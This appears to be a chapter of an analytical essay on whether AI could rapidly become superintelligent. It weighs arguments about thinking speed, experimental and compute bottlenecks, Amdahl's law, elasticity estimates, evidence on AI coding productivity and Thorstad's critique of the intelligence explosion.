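Deutsch's account of prehistory illustrates the difference between a small chance and none. He argues that early humans had the mental capacity to innovate, but that for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that a typical generation saw no progress. Their brains alone were not enough, but progress did occur over much longer periods. Greater speed could not have ended a complete standstill, but if this near-standstill lasted 300,000 years and everything in those people's lives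 had run a thousand times faster, it would have lasted 300 years.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about what speed would do for a mind that is already exceptional. Aaronson proposed a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the original and starts with the physics known in 1904. He would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

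Pinker doubted that this would count as superintelligence and also argued that a thousandfold gain in speed would hardly help. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a blind search that runs a thousand times faster gets only slightly further in the same time. Pinker concluded that scientific progress requires a thinker who looks in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be, and that this depends on the quality of the intelligence as well as its speed.

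Aaronson answered that this changes the example. His simulation is already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before it is sped up. He chose Einstein to avoid assuming an ability that might be impossible. If thinking is computation, a simulated Einstein is possible in principle, and so is a faster one. In terms of the attempts example, Pinker describes a search with almost no chance of success, while Aaronson starts with someone whose chance was high enough to succeed several times in one career.

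Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, instead imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. He wrote that the likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Such a scientist might have had as high an IQ as Einstein, so Davis doubted that more speed has much to do with genius. He allowed that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, leaving aside Einstein's need to talk to other people. But he saw no basis for confidence about what would come next.

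Einstein's later career somewhat supports this doubt. He spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, without success. The simulation, running a thousand times faster, would get through those thirty years in eleven days and might spend the rest of the year on the same dead end. Aaronson accepted that a thousand years of thought might not produce much more than Einstein's actual career did, but he called this a radical position that nobody should adopt by default.

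Even on Davis's estimate, the simulation does more for theoretical physics in a week than any living person could, if it does not have to wait for experiments. That is superhuman in one field, well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Aaronson's larger group, with simulated writers and mathematicians and thousands of copies of each, comes closer. Its members could also abandon one another's dead ends, as scientists do now, but this improvement would come from having many different minds rather than from running any one of them faster.

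### Speed and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes several forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than people at what they can already do. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that work together.

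In a second debate with Pinker, Aaronson (2022, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*) described a quality superintelligence as a mind as far beyond John von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He explicitly excluded mere memory and calculating speed. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and recognise but no real physiology provides. Aaronson replied that the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the human brain, and that evolution did not optimise it for algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think the brain was anywhere near the limit of what physics allows.

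These are good reasons to think better brains are possible, though they do not show how much better a mind could be. Bostrom has an answer to people who say speed is irrelevant. He thinks each form of superintelligence he distinguishes could eventually produce the others. A team of engineers who thought a thousand times faster could do a century of design work in about five weeks. If people could design a quality superintelligence in a century, the faster team could design one in those five weeks, plus any delays for testing, without being more insightful than people at the start.

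Bostrom estimates that electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a single step of thought may take many operations. But the estimate does make a thousandfold speed-up seem more plausible.

The line between speed and quality blurs when there is no time limit. Anyone with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including the program of a quality superintelligence, and would eventually write down the same answers. In this sense, the superintelligence would only be faster. But if an answer took 10¹⁵ steps, a person performing one step a second would need about 32 million years, so the difference in speed could be decisive in practice.

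### Deutsch on universal minds

Deutsch uses the same fact about computation to argue that no mind can surpass the human mind in kind. He says that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. In his view, the human brain is a universal computer, so people can think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He adds that technology can remove both limitations.

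In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Deutsch argued that no concept can require a special kind of brain. He was responding to people such as the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch reasoned that if some part of the brain were necessary for mathematical insight, it would still only receive and send signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He guessed that future surgeons could install a human mind in an ape's brain by altering its neurons, though he thought this would be highly immoral.

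On this view, Walsh's dog fails at chess mainly because it runs the wrong program, which extra speed does not change. Deutsch and Bringsjord therefore agree that finding the program is the hard part. But Deutsch believes that AGI is possible. He argues that machines could outperform people only in speed and memory, and only until people equip themselves with the same technology.

Like Chollet's claim about learning efficiency, this objection leaves open the possibility that a machine no different from us in kind could still be much better than us in practically every field, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. Deutsch himself said that people could not solve some travelling salesman problems in the lifetime of the universe.

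Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use it, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I". But a pencil does not speed up its user's neurons, and no existing technology lets people think at a computer's speed. If such technology arrives, its users will be far more capable than anyone alive now, so Deutsch's argument assumes that something like a speed superintelligence is possible.

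A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also objects that carrying out the steps of a thought is not the same as understanding it. A person could build an enormous computer that simulated a human in perfect detail and still not understand the simulation. Einstein's pencil helped because the important results ended up in his own head, where he could reason with them. Deutsch could answer that someone with enough extra memory could take in the whole explanation, and nothing in the theory of computation forbids this. But that answer applies to people whose brains have been extensively changed, and it gives little reason to think that present-day people could follow the explanation.

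Deutsch explains most differences between people in the same way. Patel told him that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, because an obstacle shared by so many people must be in what they have learned, not in their brains. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Even if he is right, people take years to learn, while engineers can copy a trained program to another computer in minutes. Machines could have this advantage without being able to think anything that people cannot.

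### More computation without faster chips

The thousand attempts can run on many computers at once, though the phrase "physical computing speed" suggests a single machine that runs ever faster. A thousand ordinary computers making one attempt each can finish at the same time as one computer a thousand times faster making all of them, and the total amount of computation is the same. Walsh notes that the speed of individual processors may have plateaued and that computers now process data faster by doing many things at once, a little like the brain.

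Adding computers helps less when each step depends on the result of the one before. A chain of a thousand such steps takes as long on a thousand computers as on one, and only a faster computer can finish it sooner. The reading group's summary gives a similar example of people looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

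In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that engineers can always raise raw speed with enough parallelism, so it is hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence. He thought a large memory with efficient retrieval might matter more. That may be true of recognising patterns, which was his example. But computation can be easy to buy and still be useful, and the attempts example shows when it is worth buying.

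Computation can also help with finding the process, which Bringsjord treats as a separate and harder problem than running it. In machine learning, engineers write a training procedure, and most of the computation goes into searching for settings that work. The stone-game program described earlier, for instance, found its winning strategy by playing practice games against itself. Walsh gives a larger example, quoting the AI researcher Yann LeCun on why neural networks had not previously broken records in speech recognition: "they were not big enough". The same general approach began to succeed with bigger networks and more data, which required more processing power.

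Bringsjord expected machine learning to reach a dead end because it only approximates the functions people want. Walsh, whose reservation is more limited, pointed out in 2016 that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and that people had made every improvement to the learning algorithms by thinking hard. Yampolskiy agrees that a system which merely acquires more memory or faster processors has not become better at improving itself. It would have to invent a better kind of memory or a better algorithm to do that. More computation can therefore produce a more capable system without starting an intelligence explosion.

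Developers can also use more computation after someone asks a question. A language model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. This answer-time computation can raise performance without changing the trained model or the chips.

Epoch AI's runs on FrontierMath problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős fit this pattern. The runs solved two problems within a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. Extra attempts may explain the difference, but only partly if the later ones also used other models or methods. The result is also little evidence of whether more attempts would solve the remaining problems, since the chance of success per attempt may be one in a thousand for some and zero for others.

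More reasoning does not always help. Grok 4.7, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly scored 42, 46 and 46 on an index of AI capability at three increasing levels of reasoning. Averages can hide gains on a few hard tasks, and three settings of one model are weak evidence. But we would expect this result if most of the model's remaining errors come from things it doesn't know or cannot do, which longer reasoning would not correct.

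## The objection that fast thinking must wait for the world

Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that nobody has observed. Kevin Kelly used this point to argue against a fast takeoff in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his term for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Science also needs experiments, and thinking faster does not make an experiment finish sooner.

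Kelly imagines that people recognise a superhuman AI on the web on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and he expects "not much" to happen the next day. He is responding to a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more hours, emails orders to laboratories and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology two days later.

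His main example is ageing. He thinks the existing literature contains too little data for any intelligence to work out from it how the human body functions. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone still has to check them against slow experiments on real cells.

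None of this makes superintelligence impossible. Kelly sees nothing in the universe or in our minds that would prevent a machine as smart as people, and he thinks a smarter one is probably possible too. He has no doubt that it would speed up science, but he denies that great discoveries would follow within a day or even a year. In 2017 he listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he said lacked evidence.

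### Anissimov's reply

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013), asking how much data a given conclusion requires and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

On the first question, he lists inventions that seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of data. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first one known to have carried people flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw cells through a microscope until the seventeenth century. He also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information.

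The balloon is a good example of a discovery that needed little new data, but it doesn't show how common such discoveries are. The portrait is weaker evidence. Participants could recognise Napoleon from 168 bits because they had already seen many better pictures of him, and someone who had never seen a picture of him would have learned almost nothing. A superintelligence would have all of published biology as background, but Kelly claims that this doesn't yet include what is needed to understand ageing.

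On the second question, Anissimov proposes four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. One existing machine tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A more intelligent scientist might learn from ten experiments what others would need a thousand to learn.

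How much time this saves depends on the research. If each of the 1,536 tests lasts a year, the results still take a year. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra machines help much less. Anissimov suggests that doctors might overcome ageing by repairing damage faster than it builds up, without fully understanding cells. But to confirm that a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, they would have to wait for years, unless an early sign in the body reliably predicted the outcome. Choosing experiments well looks more promising because it can remove whole rounds of work. If a project would normally take twenty rounds of six months each, a scientist who needs only four finishes in two years instead of ten.

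Anissimov cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up, and credits it with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before, though he calls the figure subjective. Radar and jet engines were already well under way when the war began. The rest of the speed-up came from money, staff and factories as well as from harder thinking. An AI could provide staff by copying itself, but it would still have to get the factories built.

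Anissimov and Kelly agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Anissimov accepts that progress requires experiments and that physical tests have to verify simulations. He wrongly treats Kelly as believing that a mind ten million times faster than ours would have a negligible effect on science, since Kelly hoped that discovery would be "significantly accelerated". They disagree about the size of the speed-up. AlphaFold gives both some support, because it can replace many new experiments but depended on decades of old ones.

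### What computing can and cannot compress

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) examines which processes faster computers can shorten. Sandberg estimates that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows, so computation itself could become much faster. Better algorithms may add further, unpredictable gains.

Signals already travel close to the speed of light, which is the limit. Radio waves nearly reach it, and signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of it. A message from London to New York and back, along some 5,600 kilometres of fibre each way, therefore takes at least 53 thousandths of a second. A person would hardly notice the delay, but to a mind that ran a million times faster it would feel like about 15 hours. Such a mind has to be physically compact or accept long delays in communication between its parts.

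Faster sensors collect less signal in each reading. If 1,000 particles of light arrive each second, a sensor that takes ten readings a second catches about 100 in each, but one that takes 1,000 readings catches about one, which is too few to distinguish the signal from random variation. Machines that move things are also slow to respond, and larger ones are generally slower. Sandberg concludes that fast computation is most useful to small systems in places with strong signals. This favours Anissimov's tiny vacuum chamber, but fast computation offers little help with an experiment that has to be large, such as a collider.

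Software testing shows both effects. A fast computer quickly exposes faults in a program's internal workings. Other faults appear only when a user does something unusual, so finding them takes as long as it takes a user to do it. A company can recruit more testers, but each one still uses the software at human speed.

### Amdahl's law

Some tasks consist of steps that must follow one another, and Sandberg identifies this as the cause of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Amdahl was concerned with adding processors to a computer, but the arithmetic applies to any project in which only part of the work speeds up. If a share *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

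1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 weeks of thinking and 10 of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 1,000 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the 10 weeks remain. The whole project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9 times faster. Any further increase in the speed of thought can save at most those 15 hours, so the overall speedup never reaches 10 times.

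| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

This counts against the two-day scenario that Kelly attacked. It counts less against forecasts of rapid change in general, because a 9.9-fold speed-up would still fit a century of research into about ten years.

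The law also treats the ten weeks of experiments as fixed, but a fast thinker could use some of its extra thought to plan them. If two weeks of well-chosen experiments could replace the ten, the project would take two weeks and 15 hours, and the speed-up would be about 48 instead of 9.9. The speed-up therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and economists have a standard way of measuring that.

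### How far research labour can replace computing power

AI experiments consist of training and testing models on computers, so researchers mostly wait for computing power rather than for cells or colliders. Some forecasters expect a *software-only* explosion, in which AI systems that do research improve algorithms ever faster without more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four shortages that could weaken this feedback loop: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train new models.

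Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on computing power for experiments. Their central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff and the company responds by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

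Let *K* be computing power for research, *L* research labour and γ the weight on computing power. Research effort *F* is then

*F* = (γ*K*ʳ + (1 − γ)*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K* to the power γ times *L* to the power 1 − γ. Suppose γ is 0.1, *K* and *L* both start at 1, and computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
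|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 501 | no limit |
| 2 | 816 | no limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 reproduces Amdahl's law with 90% thinking. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only explosion then requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were so, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

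Even with σ at 0.5, though, research in the table goes almost ten times faster before it levels off.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They combined headcounts, wages from company accounts and job sites, and rental prices for AI chips. Then they checked how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

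The baseline calculation gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. The other calculation replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

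The two results differ because the largest models grew so much. Suppose a company buys 100 times more computing power, but its largest model also takes 100 times more computing power to train. In the baseline calculation, the company has 100 times more of a cheaper input. In the calculation based on full-size experiments, it can run only as many as before, and each one costs far more. Over the period, computing got much cheaper relative to wages, but the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

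Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The baseline estimate fell to 0.89, just on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently. The data also come from companies that were hiring people, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the research workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold.

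Whitfill and Wu summarise how people who expect a software-only explosion answer the low estimate. With more labour, a company can design experiments more carefully, drop the unpromising ones and try ideas on small models first. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the full-size one, the same computing power allows a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu include such a multiplier in their model and find that a constant one leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For this answer to work, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, which is possible, but these data cannot test it. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a large and expensive trial, and Whitfill and Wu note in support that an algorithm that suits a small model such as GPT-2 may be bad for a much larger one such as GPT-4.

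### When people are the bottleneck

Human labour, another of the four possible shortages, is easier to observe because programmers already use AI tools that speed up only part of their job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

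Some of that rise may have had other causes. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

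Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept pace by having AI do much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues could not rule out harm that takes longer to appear, such as code that is harder to maintain.

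*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains from AI tools through to finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

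The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated because the first figure includes autonomous agents, which work without supervision. The second figure leaves them out because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. For interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, the gains shrink at each stage, from 741% for lines of code to 109% for commits, 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps overall but no increase in total use.

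They estimate that σ between one stage's output and the human effort at the next is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. In their model, if a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, and the effort stays fixed, an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only 26%. But the effort need not stay fixed. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Brian Eastwood that AI can also clear some of the later bottlenecks, as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

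Both studies support the general point behind Kelly's objection, that speeding up one stage of a project can speed up the whole project much less. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a software company needs customers, while an AI laboratory can use an unreleased improvement in its next experiment, and a test score often shows quickly whether a new training method works. But neither study measures the wait for computing power, which may slow AI research more than it slows ordinary programming. Counts of pull requests and releases are also a poor measure of how valuable the work was.

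The tools in these studies left part of the work to people, while a software-only explosion starts with machines that can do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, people do the rest, and computing power is unlimited. Research capacity then approaches

*L*/(1 − α)ⁿ, where *n* = 1/(1 − σ).

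Here *L* is human labour, and σ, which is below 1, measures how well research tasks can substitute for one another. If they cannot substitute at all, σ is 0 and *n* is 1. Research can then go at most 10 times faster when AI does 90% of the tasks, 100 times faster at 99% and 1,000 times faster at 99.9%. The last few tasks therefore matter most. A study of programmers who still review and release their own software cannot show how soon machines will take over those tasks. If machines do, human labour will no longer limit the speed of research, but computing power still may.

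## The argument that capability growth will slow

Even if AI takes over every research task and never runs short of computing power, progress could slow because each discovery is harder to make than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad builds much of his case against an intelligence explosion on this possibility. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes how fast machines would improve and how long rapid improvement could last, but he doesn't claim that mathematics or physics rules out superintelligence.

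### Growth that does not last

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude ahead of people. "Accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that rises by 2% a year gains a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth stays the same, and it takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most people who predict an explosion mean hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's equations.

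Curves of this kind have fitted real data before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

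Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then leveling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one stalls, so a "cascade of S-curves" keeps the overall trend exponential. This is a reasonable description of computing hardware so far, but nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive in time. Even a curve that eventually levels off can rise a long way first, though, and the history of population does not help predict how far AI will get.

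Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that explosive growth in capability will be sustained. The claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical limits, such as the heat that dense circuits produce, will close off some routes to growth. The other two reasons, which have more quantitative support, are that good ideas become harder to find and that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance.

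### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish in shallow water are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in this field fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry put far more labour and money into research. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty as human researchers, because few easy discoveries remain, whoever works on the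 problem.

The eighteen-fold fall was spread over 43 years, or about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If chips had done the research, so that research effort doubled whenever the number of transistors doubled, effort would have grown by 100% with each doubling. Only 14% was needed to keep a steady pace, so the doublings would have come faster and faster. In terms of Thorstad's pond, an explosion requires the number of anglers to grow faster than the fish become scarce, and his figures describe only how scarce the fish become.

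### Linear gains from exponential computing

Thorstad argues that if doubling the hardware makes a machine only slightly more intelligent, it adds little research effort. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line.

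Whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent go from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1. To find out whether AI can speed up its own development, researchers need to know how much more research a system can do when its score rises, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

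### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers's defence relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent ones. In support, he points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

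Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also objects that the argument shifts between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. And Turing's success suggests that his design ability was far above average, not slightly above.

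These objections show that Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. He wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on it, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. The thesis could still be true, and Chalmers also argues that even if machines come close to the limits of good algorithms, they could gain enormously in speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Thorstad's doubts about hardware still apply, since such a gain in speed would require far better computers.

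Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a more explicit model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one unit of improvement. Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, so improvement gets easier as the system improves. Suppose that human effort alone would double *I* every 18 months, and that the system, starting at *I* = 1, adds as much effort as the people do and more as it improves. Then

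d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*), with *k* = (ln 2)/18 per month.

The first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and *I* becomes infinite at 18 months. These match the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom.

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is that computers have doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, as the eighteen-fold figure shows, and that doubling hardware capacity did not double intelligence.

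His first correction has less effect than he thinks. He concludes that recalcitrance in hardware has been rising, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per *unit* of improvement, not per doubling. If transistor counts double every two years, a doubling that starts in 2014 adds about three million times as many transistors as one that started in 1971. It takes 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor falls by a factor of about 165,000. With recalcitrance falling that fast, Bostrom's equation would still produce hyperbolic growth.

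The second correction weakens Bostrom's argument much more. Suppose that each doubling of transistors *adds* one point of intelligence instead of doubling intelligence. Each new point then takes 14% more effort than the last, so the effort required grows exponentially. A machine whose effort is proportional to its points can increase that effort only linearly, so it eventually can't keep up, and progress slows. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on his claim that better hardware has produced linear gains, and on whether those gains are linear when measured by the ability to do research.

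### McDermott's shrinking steps

In his commentary on Chalmers, the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the purely mathematical objection that a series of improvements, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". The earlier example of shrinking gains is a series of this kind, since each gain was half the last and the machines never got more than about a fifth beyond the best human.

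Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude this case. They require each generation to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. If δ is 1 point, a hundred generations gain at least 100 points. This requirement makes his argument valid but doesn't show that machines will meet it. Chalmers accepts that a critic can still deny that every machine in the series will be able to build one that much better.

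A minimum gain per generation also does not limit how long each generation takes. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten generations take 1,023 years. Chalmers's conclusion that superintelligence will follow within decades of the first superhuman machine therefore requires a limit on delays as well as a minimum gain.

McDermott added that no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires an extendible method only to get somewhat beyond human level, and that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

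Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in his audience. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the flaw may be that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's limited capacity brings diminishing returns. Engineers can enlarge an AI system when it reaches its capacity, but they still have to find out whether the larger system is proportionately better at design.

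### When growth speeds up and when it slows

Economists combine these considerations in a model of innovation that goes back to Charles Jones (1995). In a simple version for AI,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁻ᵇ⁺ˡ.

*A* is AI capability, *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *l* is the return to added research effort, which AI supplies in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is *A*ˡ/*A*ᵇ. As AI improves, the added research effort raises this rate, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. The growth rate rises over time if *l* is greater than *b* and falls if *l* is smaller.

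Suppose *b* is 1. If *l* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If *l* is 1.3, each takes 0.81 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 5.3 times as long as the first. The table shows the total time when the first doubling takes one year.

| Return to effort, *l* | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about 1,000,000 times) | Endless doublings |
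|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 years | 273 years | never completed |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 20 years | never completed |
| 1.3 | 4.7 years | 5.2 years | 5.3 years |

In the first row, AI never stops improving, and a thousandfold gain in thirty years would still transform AI. So someone can accept Thorstad's conclusion that there will be no intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence within a lifetime. No real system would follow the last column to its end, because *b* and *l* would change as machines approached physical limits.

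The ratio *l*/*b* is the return to research, and an explosion in this model requires it to exceed 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, base their analysis of AI software on the same threshold. For chips, if *l* is 1 and *A* is the number of transistors, an eighteen-fold fall in productivity over 21.5 doublings gives a *b* of about 0.19 and a return of about 5. That is far above the threshold, but the model assumes that research effort grows in proportion to *A*, which is implausible when *A* is the number of transistors on a chip.

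There are also reasons to expect a low *l*. A thousand researchers working in parallel may duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued that such constraints could delay a singularity even after machines automate research.

### Measured trends

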